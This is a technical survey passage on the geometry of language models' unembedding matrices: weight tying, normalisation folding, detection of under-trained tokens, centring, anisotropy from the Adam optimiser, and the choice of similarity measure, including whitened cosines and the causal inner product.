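Output matrices change faster than input matrices early in training. After 20,000 steps, the rows of the untied OLMo-1B's output matrix had a mean cosine of 0.56 with their random starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix. In the untied OLMo-7B, the figures after 50,000 steps were 0.38 and 0.75. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B and measured the input and output gradients separately, the output gradient made up about 70 per cent of their combined size over the first 1,000 steps.

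To test whether this imbalance shapes the matrix, they trained another tied OLMo-1B with the input gradient multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but tiny and from one run per setting. If the original split of 70 to 30 still applied, multiplying the input gradient by five would have made it about twice as large as the output gradient. The matrix still stayed much closer to the output matrix, so gradient size is probably not the whole explanation. It likely also matters that only the output gradient reaches every row at every position.

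Because the output role dominates, a tied matrix seems to work less well as an input embedding. Lopardo and colleagues used the tuned lens, which fits a map from each layer's hidden state to the model's final prediction, and measured the remaining error. At the input layer, the error was about 9.2 bits in the tied version of OLMo-1B and 7.0 in the untied one. It was about 17 bits in GPT-Neo (tied) and 7 in Pythia (untied), and about 25 in Qwen3-4B (tied) and 12 in Qwen3-8B (untied). The tied models' input vectors are thus harder to convert into predictions, although later layers may compensate for this.

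The models in each of the three pairs differ in more than tying. The OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset. GPT-Neo and Pythia were trained on the same text collection but come from separate projects. Qwen3-8B is twice the size of Qwen3-4B, and Qwen has not published the training data for either. These differences could account for much of the tuned-lens gap. They are less likely to explain why the tied matrix is more similar to the untied model's output matrix than to its input matrix, because both of those matrices come from the same model.

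A more serious alternative explanation is that the input matrix has moved less from its random starting values and so retains more of them. Those values are specific to its training run, so no other model's matrix can match them. Some of the input matrix's lower similarity may therefore come from this noise instead of its role. The Pythia-1B figures suggest that the difference shrinks with longer training. By the end, the cosine with the starting values was 0.32 for the input matrix and 0.21 for the output matrix.

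### Carrying findings from one matrix to the other

The rows of a tied matrix can reasonably be used as unembedding vectors, provided one takes into account that they are also input embeddings. In OLMo and Qwen3, about three of a token's ten nearest neighbours differ between the tied matrix and the untied output matrix. Some of these mismatches may come from the input role and others from differences between the models. A single unexpected neighbour in a tied matrix is therefore weak evidence about how the model predicts a token. A pattern across hundreds of tokens is stronger evidence, especially if it also appears in an untied output matrix.

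Findings about untied input embeddings need to be tested again on the output matrix, since the two matrices of an untied model shared only 3.7 to 6.1 of ten nearest neighbours. For example, Yao and Xu found the tokens "/a" to "/d" close together in the input embeddings, but they may not be close in the output matrix. Some patterns occur in both tied and untied models, such as the clusters of similarly spelled tokens that *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports.

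In 67 of the 190 untied repositories, Liu and colleagues found usable tokens whose input vectors had lengths below one millionth. If a token never occurs in the training text, its input vector receives no gradient, and weight decay shrinks it at every step. Its output vector still receives a gradient whenever the model gives the token any probability. Of the 979 tokens with near-zero input vectors that Liu and colleagues sampled, 92 per cent had output vectors at least 0.3 times as long as the vocabulary's median. None of the 101 tied models had usable tokens with near-zero vectors, because the output gradient also keeps the shared vector from shrinking to near zero.

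Subtracting the same vector from every unembedding vector leaves the probabilities unchanged in an untied model, but in a tied model it also changes every input to the first layer. To compare neighbours without changing the model, one can subtract the vector from a copy of the matrix.

Sharing a matrix also does not make a token's input vector a hidden state that predicts the same token. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, point out that reading a vector out through the matrix exactly reverses reading it in only if WᵀW is the identity matrix, which ordinary tying does not guarantee. They designed a variant that does guarantee it, which improved further training of existing models but gave mixed results when they trained models from scratch.

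In a tied model, we cannot tell from the neighbours which role, input or output, brought two tokens together. This affects much work on the Gemma family, since PyTorch's documentation describes all Gemma models as tied. If "Run" and " run" are close in Gemma 3, it may be because similar contexts predict both, because the network benefits from reading both in the same way, or both. Looking up the pair in both matrices of an untied model, such as OLMo 2, can show which role is enough to produce the similarity in that model. The result makes one explanation more plausible for Gemma but does not settle the question, because the models also differ in tokenizer, data and architecture. Qwen3 allows a closer comparison, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B share a tokenizer and most of their design.

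## Preparing the rows: normalisation, the shared direction and untrained tokens

Several things distort comparisons between the raw rows of an output matrix. The normalisation layer just before the matrix rescales each coordinate, some rows belong to tokens the model never learned, and most rows share a component that does not affect the predictions. Token frequency also influences the rows' lengths and directions. The steps below address these problems in order and should run on a 32-bit copy of the matrix to keep rounding errors small.

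### Folding in the final normalisation

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use RMSNorm as their final normalisation. It divides the vector x from the last block by its root mean square, which gives x̂, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g:

h = g ⊙ x̂, where x̂ = x / √(mean of x_j²)

The symbol ⊙ stands for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The gain can move from the hidden state to the row without changing the logit:

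z_i = w_i · (g ⊙ x̂) = (g ⊙ w_i) · x̂

The folded row for token i is g ⊙ w_i, the raw unembedding row w_i multiplied elementwise by the gain g of the final normalisation layer. In an untied model, doubling one coordinate of the gain and halving the matching column of the unembedding matrix leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosines between raw rows. The folded rows stay the same, so their cosines don't depend on how training split the scale between the gain and the matrix.

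Suppose the toy model's hidden state (2, 1) came from x̂ = (1, 1) and a gain of (2, 1). Folding the gain into the rows gives (2.0, 0.2) for " run", (1.8, 0.5) for " runs" and (−1.0, 0.3) for " table". The logits are still 2.2, 2.3 and −0.7, but the cosine between " run" and " runs" rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and the cosine between " run" and " table" falls from −0.74 to −0.92.

GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned offset b:

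h = g ⊙ x̂ + b, where x̂ = (x − mean of x_j) / (standard deviation of x_j)

z_i = (g ⊙ w_i) · x̂ + w_i · b

The folded row is the same as before, but each token now also has a constant, w_i · b. The coordinates of x̂ always add up to zero, so adding the same number to every coordinate of a folded row doesn't change the token's logit. Subtracting the row's mean from each of its coordinates removes this irrelevant component.

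One can check the folding on a few sentences by comparing the model's own logits with those computed from the folded rows and x̂. They should match apart from rounding. A mismatch often comes from how the software stores the gain. Gemma 3's code, for example, stores the gain minus one, so the multiplier is one plus the stored weight. Some analysis libraries already fold in the gain when they load a model, so folding again would apply it twice.

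### Output biases and soft-capping

A few models, such as GPT-J and Phi-2, add a bias to each logit (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*). Like the constant w_i · b from LayerNorm, this bias raises or lowers a token's logit by the same amount in every context. It is not part of the row, so a comparison of rows leaves it out, but the check against the model's logits has to include it.

Gemma 2 limits the size of its logits with soft-capping. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, give the formula, with a default of 30 for c:

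z_i ← c · tanh(z_i / c)

A shift common to all logits no longer cancels when a model soft-caps them. For example, the cap turns logits of 20 and 18 into 17.5 and 16.1, which gives odds of about 3.9 to 1 between the two tokens. If every logit were 20 lower, the cap would barely change the two values, 0 and −2, and the odds would be about 7.4 to 1. Centring the rows of such a model is still useful for comparing them, but predictions have to be computed with the original matrix.

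### Removing padding rows and under-trained tokens

Padding rows usually come after the last token in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so you can find them by comparing the tokenizer's size with the number of rows. Under-trained tokens are harder to find because they look like ordinary vocabulary entries. Many exist because the developers built the tokenizer and trained the model on different text. Others are left over from byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains both the username " TheNitromeFan" and the fragment " TheNitrome".

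Land and Bartolo detect under-trained tokens by the similar directions in which training pushes their rows. They average the rows of tokens known to be unused and compute each row's cosine distance from that average:

distance_i = 1 − cos(w_i, u), where u is the mean row of the known unused tokens

Suitable reference tokens include padding rows, placeholders that the developers reserved for later use, and the byte values F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8 text. For untied models, Land and Bartolo mainly use the length of the input vector instead, because weight decay shrinks the input vectors of tokens that never occur in training.

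The input indicator can miss tokens whose output rows are untrained. For example, a start-of-text marker appears in every input but is never the correct next token. In AI21's Jamba model, training has clearly affected this marker's embedding, yet the highest probability the model gave it in Land and Bartolo's tests was about 10⁻⁸. An analysis of unembedding vectors should therefore also use the cosine distance.

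The input indicator also depends on how the developers applied weight decay. In Pythia, only weights that took part in a computation decay, so the input vectors of unused tokens stay short but do not reach zero. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so one has to identify unused tokens by the direction of their output rows instead. The lengths of these rows are less useful because they often stay far from zero even for unused tokens.

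The indicators rank tokens but don't provide a cut-off, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2 per cent with three repetitive prompts meant to make the model produce each token. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1 per cent in all three. In OLMo 7B v1.7, this confirmed 175 of 993 candidates, and testing the other tokens as well raised the total only to 191. For the same model, they could also compare the indicators with token counts from the training text, and they found a strong correlation over ten orders of magnitude.

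| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 | 0.03% |
| GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones need their own tests. The test confirmed about four times as many tokens in Gemma 2B as in Gemma 7B, even though the two models have the same vocabulary. Pythia's figure is probably low because its developers built the tokenizer on the same text collection they used for training.

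Under-trained tokens left in the matrix appear in the neighbour lists of rare words and of each other. A list that mixes usernames, pieces of code and fragments of unrelated scripts is a typical sign of them. These tokens also shift the mean row slightly. If they make up 1 per cent of the rows, the mean moves by 1 per cent of the distance between their mean and the mean of the remaining rows.

### Centring the rows

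Centring subtracts the mean row μ from each of the V remaining rows:

w*_i = w_i − μ, where μ = (1/V) Σ_i w_i

Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that the mean logit equals μ · h, so centring makes it zero without changing the probabilities. In practice, rounding can change the probabilities when the logits are large. In their example, one token has a logit of 128.5 and ten others have 128, so the first token's probability should be 0.142. A low-precision number format may round 128.5 down to 128, which lowers that probability to 0.091. A large common component can therefore disturb training, although it contains no information about which token comes next.

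The same component raises the cosine between every pair of rows. Suppose each row is the sum of μ and a specific part of length s, and that the specific parts are perpendicular to μ and to each other. The tokens have nothing specific in common, yet the cosine between any two rows is

cos(w_i, w_j) = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + s²)

If two rows share a common part and their specific parts are orthogonal, their cosine is 0.5 when the common part is as long as each specific part, and 0.9 when it is three times as long. Centring reduces the cosine to about zero.

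Computing the cosine for a few thousand random pairs of tokens can show whether centring is needed. If random pairs score nearly as high as related ones, the raw cosines mostly measure the common component. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports no gap between related and random pairs before centring in the embeddings of several language models.

For a model with RMSNorm, the first three steps come down to a few lines of code:

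```python
W = model.get_output_embeddings().weight.detach().float()
W = W * gain              # gain of the final RMSNorm
W = W[keep]               # real, trained tokens only
W = W - W.mean(dim=0)     # subtract the mean row
```

The mean row is a convenient vector to subtract, but not the only possible one.

### Anisotropy in published models

Researchers first found anisotropy in word vectors and later in language models. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, Mu and Viswanath showed in 2018 that trained word vectors share a large mean and a few dominant directions related to frequency. Subtracting the mean and removing those directions improved results on downstream tasks. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described a similar effect in text-generating models and called it representation degeneration. Stollenwerk and colleagues recount that researchers at the time thought the embeddings occupied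 a narrow cone. In 2021, Biś and colleagues showed that the embeddings are instead spread almost evenly around their own centre, which has moved away from the origin.

Ethayarajh also wrote about anisotropy in 2019, but in the hidden states of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, which differ for each occurrence of a word. The term can therefore refer to either the hidden states or the rows of the matrix. Centring the rows removes their common component but does not change the hidden states.

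Measures of anisotropy differ in whether they depend on the mean of the vectors. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) uses one that does. It sums exp(c · w_i) over the vocabulary for each principal direction c, then divides the smallest sum by the largest. A value of 1 means that no direction stands out. IsoScore (2022) uses only the covariance of the vectors, so it ignores the mean. A matrix can therefore look very uneven on one measure and fairly even on the other.

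*Kronecker Embeddings* gives the length of the mean vector and the average raw cosine between pairs of rows for the input matrices of six models. The last column below estimates the ratio of the mean vector's length to that of a typical row. The estimate is the square root of the reported cosine, because the average cosine equals the square of this ratio if all rows have the same length.

| Model | Length of mean vector | Average raw cosine | Estimated relative length | Tied |
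|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 | no |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 | yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 | yes |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 | no |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 | no |

*Kronecker Embeddings* uses the first column to describe GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, excluding SmolLM2. But multiplying a matrix by 100 makes its mean vector 100 times as long without changing any cosines. GPT-OSS's low average cosine suggests that its mean vector is long mainly because its rows are long. SmolLM2 probably has the larger shift relative to the length of its rows. These estimates are rough because row lengths vary and the reported cosines have only two decimals.

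Liu and colleagues list both GPT-OSS models as untied, so tied embeddings don't explain the long mean vector in GPT-OSS, though the paper also suggests them as a possible cause. The figure of 21.99 therefore does not describe the model's unembedding vectors, and the same holds for the DeepSeek and Qwen figures. Only the figures for the three tied models describe unembedding vectors, as they are before folding.

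### Why the average row moves

Biś and colleagues attributed the shift to a "common enemy effect". At each position, training pushes every row except the correct token's away from the current hidden state, so these rows all move in the same direction. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk object that this explanation leaves out the size of the pushes, which together exactly cancel the pull on the correct token's row under plain gradient descent.

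They trace the shift to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients, called the second moment, and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average. In their measurements, the second moment of a token's row was roughly proportional to the token's frequency. A token that is 100 times rarer therefore gets steps about 10 times larger relative to its gradient, so the changes to the rows no longer cancel.

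In the earlier toy example, " runs" was the correct token, and the three rows changed by +0.049 h, −0.046 h and −0.003 h. If " table" is 100 times rarer than the two verbs, and Adam therefore makes its step 10 times larger relative to theirs, its change becomes about −0.026 h. The three changes then add up to −0.023 h instead of zero, so the average row moves away from the hidden state. Over many positions, these movements add up along any direction the hidden states share.

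This account agrees with Yu and colleagues' 2022 finding that the gradients of rare tokens cause anisotropy. The remedy that follows from it, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk call Coupled Adam, is to give all rows the same second moment, averaged over the vocabulary. They trained models of 125 to 760 million parameters with standard Adam and with Coupled Adam, three times per setting. The ratio of the mean vector's length to that of the average row was 0.63 to 0.82 with standard Adam and 0.01 to 0.03 with Coupled Adam. Ordinary gradient descent with momentum also kept the ratio at 0.01 to 0.02 in the 125-million-parameter models, as the theory predicts.

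Coupled Adam also brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. In the small models, the average correlation on four benchmarks rose from 0.03–0.16 to 0.55–0.58. In models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, it rose from 0.52–0.55 to 0.66–0.67. These scores use raw cosines, so centring the rows of the standard models might have achieved part of the gain.

The optimiser does not fully explain the shared direction. In the largest run with Coupled Adam, the mean vector still reached 0.14 times the average row length. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the input gradient of their tied embeddings causes the remaining shift, but they did not test this. They cite Machina and Mercer, who found in 2024 that large Pythia models are more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to Pythia's untied embeddings. But untying alone does not keep the output rows centred.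 When Stollenwerk and colleagues trained untied models of 16 to 221 million parameters, the mean output row still moved far from the origin at high learning rates.

A third explanation is the transformer architecture itself. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found anisotropy in language models whose training objectives should not be affected by uneven token frequencies, and in transformers trained on data other than text. Their results concern hidden states, so they do not contradict the explanation that the optimiser shifts the rows. Changing the optimiser almost removed the row shift in otherwise identical small models, which is strong evidence that Adam is a major cause of that shift but much weaker evidence about why hidden states are anisotropic.

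### Row lengths and frequency directions

A component common to all rows and a component common to all hidden states affect the predictions differently. With m for the average final hidden state over a sample of text, the logit splits into three parts:

z_i = μ · h + (w_i − μ) · m + (w_i − μ) · (h − m)

The first part is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax, so subtracting μ does not change the predictions. The second differs between tokens but not between contexts, so a model without output biases can use it for the frequency offset. This gives the rows a frequency direction, and removing that direction changes the predictions. The third part depends on both token and context.

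Frequency can distort neighbourhoods even after centring. Suppose two words have identical specific parts of length 1, but one is common and the other rare, with frequency components of +1 and −1. Their rows have a cosine of 0. Two unrelated rare words with perpendicular specific parts of length 1 and frequency components of −1 have a cosine of 0.5. A search for a rare word's neighbours would therefore rank an unrelated rare word above a common near-synonym.

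To look for such a direction, one can average the hidden states over some text, take the dot product of this average with each centred row, and correlate the results with the logarithm of the token counts. If the rows are folded, the average has to be over x̂ instead of h. The same check is worth running on the leading principal components of the centred rows. Without token counts, a token's position in a byte-pair vocabulary is a rough substitute, because the tokenizer adds frequent pieces first.

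A strong principal component may encode something other than frequency. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the second and third singular directions of the raw matrix separate tokens with a leading space from tokens without one. Reading the tokens at both ends of a component shows what it encodes. Land and Bartolo tested how removing the first component affects their search for under-trained tokens. The number of confirmed tokens fell from 3,161 to 2,889 in Gemma 2B but hardly changed in most other models.

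Mu and Viswanath could treat frequency as noise because they wanted word vectors that reflect meaning. In an unembedding matrix, frequency is part of what each row contributes to the predictions. A sensible compromise is to use the centred rows as the main version and repeat the search with the frequency direction removed. A neighbour that appears only in the first search may be close because its frequency is similar.

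Row length also correlates with token frequency, but the direction of the correlation depends on the optimiser. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found correlations of −0.41 to −0.66 under standard Adam, so rarer tokens tended to have longer rows, and +0.69 to +0.87 under Coupled Adam. A long row is therefore not evidence that a token is common, or that its meaning is especially specific, unless the relation has been measured in the same model. Lengths need checking again after centring, because a row close to the mean may become short, and small training errors can then change its direction considerably.

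## Choosing how to measure closeness between rows

A nearest-neighbour search ranks tokens by some measure of closeness, and different measures can give different lists for the same matrix. There are five main candidates:

- The dot product, w_i · w_j, is the logit that token j would get if the final hidden state happened to equal token i's row.
- The Euclidean distance, ‖w_i − w_j‖, is the length of the difference between the two rows.
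- The raw cosine is the cosine similarity of the rows before centring.
- The centred cosine is their cosine similarity after centring.
- The whitened cosine is the cosine after centring the rows and rescaling them so that their variance is equal in every direction.

In the three-token toy model, they give these values:

| Measure | " run" and " runs" | " run" and " table" |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.00 | −0.44 |
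| Euclidean distance | 0.32 | 1.50 |
| Raw cosine | 0.95 | −0.74 |
| Centred cosine | 0.82 | −0.96 |
| Whitened cosine | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The dot product favours long rows. The row (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself but 3 with (3, 1), so a token may not be its own nearest neighbour. Euclidean distance and cosine rank rows of equal length in the same order, but the orders can differ when the lengths do. The whitened cosine is useless in the toy model, because whitening turns any three rows in two dimensions into an equilateral triangle unless they lie on one line. The whitened cosine needs many more rows than dimensions, which real matrices have.

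In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues suggest choosing a similarity measure that is unaffected by changes that leave the model's probabilities the same. A softmax classifier allows two kinds of such changes.

### Adding one vector to every row

Subtracting the average of the two verb rows turned their cosine from 0.95 into −1 in the toy model. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves that a shift can do this to any two distinct rows of any softmax classifier. The argument has four steps:

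1. Add a vector a to every row, which leaves the probabilities the same.
2. The difference between any two rows also stays the same, because a cancels.
3. Choose a = −(w_i + w_j)/2. The two rows become (w_i − w_j)/2 and −(w_i − w_j)/2, which are opposite, so their cosine is −1.
4. Choose a = w_i − 2w_j instead. The rows become 2(w_i − w_j) and w_i − w_j, which point the same way, so their cosine is 1.

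In one of Nielsen's examples, the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to every row turns them into (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), with a cosine of −1. Adding (0, −1.5) instead gives (1, −1) and (0.5, −0.5), with a cosine of 1. The Euclidean distance between the two rows is 0.71 in all three versions.

The cosine between two rows depends on the angle they form at the origin, and a shift moves the origin relative to the rows. The rows point in opposite directions if the origin lies on the line segment between them, and in the same direction if it lies farther along that line. Because the same shift applies to every row, we can't set each cosine independently, but a large enough shift brings them all close to 1.

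Centring removes this ambiguity because the mean moves with the rows. Weight decay also gives some reason to use the mean as the origin, because it penalises squared length. All shifted versions of a matrix make identical predictions, and the centred one has the smallest total squared length. But the mean still depends on the vocabulary, so a tokenizer with twice as many code tokens would give a different origin.

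### Similar rows that never share first place

Even the cosine between centred rows does not guarantee that two tokens are probable in the same contexts. Nielsen gives an example of centred rows in which two tokens have a cosine of 0.8 but can never tie for first place, because another token always beats them. The four rows below, whose mean is zero, have the same property:

| Token | Row | Logit at h = (1, 1) | Logit at h = (−1, −1) | Logit at h = (2, −1) |
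|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| D | (−2.5, −2.5) | −5 | 5 | −2.5 |

A and B have equal logits only when the two coordinates of h are equal. C then has a higher logit than both if the coordinates are positive, and D does if the coordinates are negative. At h = 0, all four logits are equal. A can still have the highest logit, as it does at h = (2, −1), but B's logit is then much lower.

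Conversely, tokens with a low cosine can be probable together. The rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) also have a mean of zero, and the first two are perpendicular. At h = (5, 5), those two tokens each have a probability of almost one half. Nielsen shows that giving all rows the same length provides no guarantee either.

There is a weaker result for rows of length 1. Let c_ij be the cosine between rows i and j, and take the hidden state h = w_i + w_j. Tokens i and j then both have the logit 1 + c_ij, while any third token k has the logit c_ik + c_jk. The third token wins only if

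c_ik + c_jk > 1 + c_ij

If i and j are each other's nearest neighbours, c_ik and c_jk are both at most c_ij, so their sum is at most 2c_ij, which is less than 1 + c_ij. Mutual nearest neighbours of equal length can therefore always tie for first place at some h, though this doesn't show that the network ever produces such a hidden state.

Euclidean distance provides a guarantee in one direction. The log-odds between two tokens are (w_i − w_j) · h, which can never exceed the distance between the rows times the length of h. With the final RMSNorm's gain folded into the rows, the normalised vector x̂ always has length √d, so

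|log(p_i / p_j)| ≤ √d × (distance between the folded rows)

With 2,560 dimensions, a distance below 0.014 between two rows ensures that neither token is ever more than twice as probable as the other. This bound is useful only for near-duplicates, because most rows are much farther apart. A large distance proves little, since the hidden states may hardly vary in the direction of the difference between the two rows.

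### Rankings depend on differences between rows

In *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, a version of this work for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Nielsen and Grivas (2026) ask which rankings of tokens a classifier can produce. For a sigmoid classifier, which makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, the cosines between all pairs of rows determine which combinations of labels are possible. Word2vec is one of their examples. For a softmax classifier, one needs the cosines between all differences of rows.

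Token i ranks above token j exactly when (w_i − w_j) · h is positive, so each difference between rows acts as a yes-or-no classifier with a threshold of zero. Together, these classifiers determine the ranking. Adding the same vector to every row leaves every difference, and therefore the ranking, unchanged.

Cosines between the rows themselves do not determine which tokens can come first. For example, three tokens could have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fourth could have either (1, 1) or (0.4, 0.4). The cosines are the same either way because only the fourth row's length changes. The fourth token comes first at h = (1, 1) if its row is (1, 1), but it can never come first if its row is (0.4, 0.4), because that row lies inside the triangle formed by the other three and its logit is always a weighted average of theirs. Nielsen and Grivas illustrate the same effect with two models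 whose rows have identical cosines but only one of which can rank a certain class first.

Comparing every difference between rows with every other is impractical in a language model. The 201,088 rows of gpt-oss have about 20 billion pairwise differences, so this would take about 2 × 10²⁰ cosines. Answering a particular question takes only a few cosines. For example, to see whether the same feature of the hidden state separates " run" from " runs" and " walk" from " walks", one can compute the cosine between those two differences.

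### Stretching the space and undoing it

The second kind of change applies an invertible matrix A to every row and the matching inverse to every hidden state:

w′_i = A w_i, h′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ h

The logits stay the same because w′_i · h′ = w_iᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ h = w_i · h. But the angles between rows can change unless A is a rotation.

Suppose we divide the first coordinate of every row in the toy model by 10 and multiply the first coordinate of every hidden state by 10. Every prediction stays the same, but the raw cosine between " run" and " table" rises from −0.74 to 0.81. Centring the rows does not fix this. The centred cosine between " run" and " runs" falls from 0.82 to −0.81, while the one between " run" and " table" rises from −0.96 to −0.05, making " table" the nearest neighbour of " run".

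This problem is older than large language models. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) points out that only rotations and uniform scaling leave cosine similarity unchanged, whereas a wider set of transformations leaves the training objectives of word embeddings unchanged. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows this in a simulated recommendation system with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. One training objective did not fix the scale of each dimension, and different reasonable scales gave very different cosines between items. Under another objective, the cosines were fixed.

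Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such maps to the hidden states of two small image classifiers and undid them in the last layer, which left all predictions unchanged. The cosines changed by an average of 0.13 in a network for handwritten digits and 0.05 in one for photographs. In both networks, the overlap between the old and new lists of ten nearest neighbours was 0.72. This overlap is the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them, so 0.72 means that roughly 8.4 of the ten stayed, although Cain reads it as 28 per cent of them changing.

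No other changes leave the probabilities the same if the hidden states span all d dimensions and the differences between rows do too. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) states that, under this condition, two models of the same dimension give identical probabilities exactly when a shift of the rows and an invertible linear map turn one into the other.

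The table shows how each measure responds to these changes.

| Measure | Shift of all rows | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | changes | same | changes | changes |
| Euclidean distance | same | same | changes, but the order stays | changes |
| Raw cosine | changes | same | same | changes |
| Centred cosine | same | same | same | changes |
| Whitened cosine | same | same | same | same |

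The whitened cosine is the only one that never changes. If the matrix C holds the V centred rows, the dot products between all whitened rows form the matrix

V · C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

Replacing C with C Aᵀ does not change this matrix, because A cancels. The matrix depends only on which sets of logits the unembedding matrix could produce from some hidden state. It ignores which hidden states the network actually produces, but the correlation between two tokens' logits over real text can take these into account.

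### Deriving the causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that whitened rows should reflect meaning, which invariance alone does not show. The argument starts with concepts that can vary independently, which the paper calls causally separable. The language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change in both ways at once.

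Each concept W has a direction u_W in the space of rows, shared by differences such as "queen" minus "king". It also has a direction v_W in the space of hidden states. Adding v_W to a hidden state makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" but does not change the odds for any separable concept Z. This means

v_W · u_W > 0 and v_W · u_Z = 0

Park and colleagues look for an inner product, uᵀ M u′, in which the directions of separable concepts are perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product. They derive it as follows:

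1. If u_Wᵀ M u_Z = 0 for all separable concepts, then M u_W meets both conditions for v_W. The matrix M thus converts row directions into hidden-state directions.
2. Assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says nothing about the value of a separable one. The scores v_W · w and v_Z · w are then uncorrelated over the vocabulary. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the rows, this gives u_Wᵀ M Σ M u_Z = 0.
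3. Assume that there are d concepts, all separable from each other, whose directions form a basis. Scale each direction so that uᵀ M u = 1 and make them the columns of a matrix G. Then Gᵀ M G = I, and Gᵀ M Σ M G is a diagonal matrix, D⁻¹.
4. It follows that M⁻¹ = G Gᵀ and Σ = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ. Choosing D = I gives M = Σ⁻¹.

The conditions leave d numbers open, one for each concept, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them in the last step. Each entry of D⁻¹ is the variance of one concept's score over the vocabulary, so setting D = I assumes that every concept varies equally. That seems unlikely, since capitalisation affects far more tokens than the difference between male and female words. The third step is also demanding, because for LLaMA-2 7B, the model they test, it requires 4,096 concepts that can all vary independently of each other.

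With M = Σ⁻¹, the causal inner product of two vectors is the ordinary dot product after multiplying both by Σ^(−1/2), which is the whitening step:

w̃_i = Σ^(−1/2) (w_i − μ)

To compute the covariance, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) divides CᵀC by the number of rows, where C again holds the centred rows. With W already centred by the earlier code, whitening takes four more lines:

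```python
S = W.T @ W / len(W)
vals, vecs = torch.linalg.eigh(S)
Z = (W @ vecs) / vals.sqrt()
Z = Z / Z.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)
```

The cosine between two tokens is then the dot product of their rows in Z. This code rotates the rows as well as rescaling them, but *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) shows that all versions of whitening differ only by a rotation and give the same cosines. In a model with LayerNorm, subtracting each folded row's own mean makes the variance zero in one direction, so that direction has to be removed before the division.

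### Testing the causal inner product

Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts by averaging the vector differences within word pairs. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under both the causal inner product and the ordinary dot product. Whitening still greatly reduced some unwanted overlaps, such as those between the direction from frequent to rare words and many unrelated concepts. In Gemma 2B, the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meaning, while the ordinary dot product did not.

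Park and colleagues suggest that the origin may matter in Gemma because the model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices. But a shift of origin cannot explain the result, because they computed the directions from differences between vectors, and a shift leaves those differences unchanged. Uneven variance is a more likely explanation. Part of it could come from the gain of the final normalisation, which whitening cancels.

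They also checked on LLaMA-2's vocabulary that the scores of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. But with M = Σ⁻¹, the covariance of the two scores is u_Wᵀ Σ⁻¹ u_Z, which equals the causal inner product, so this check adds no independent support for the assumption.

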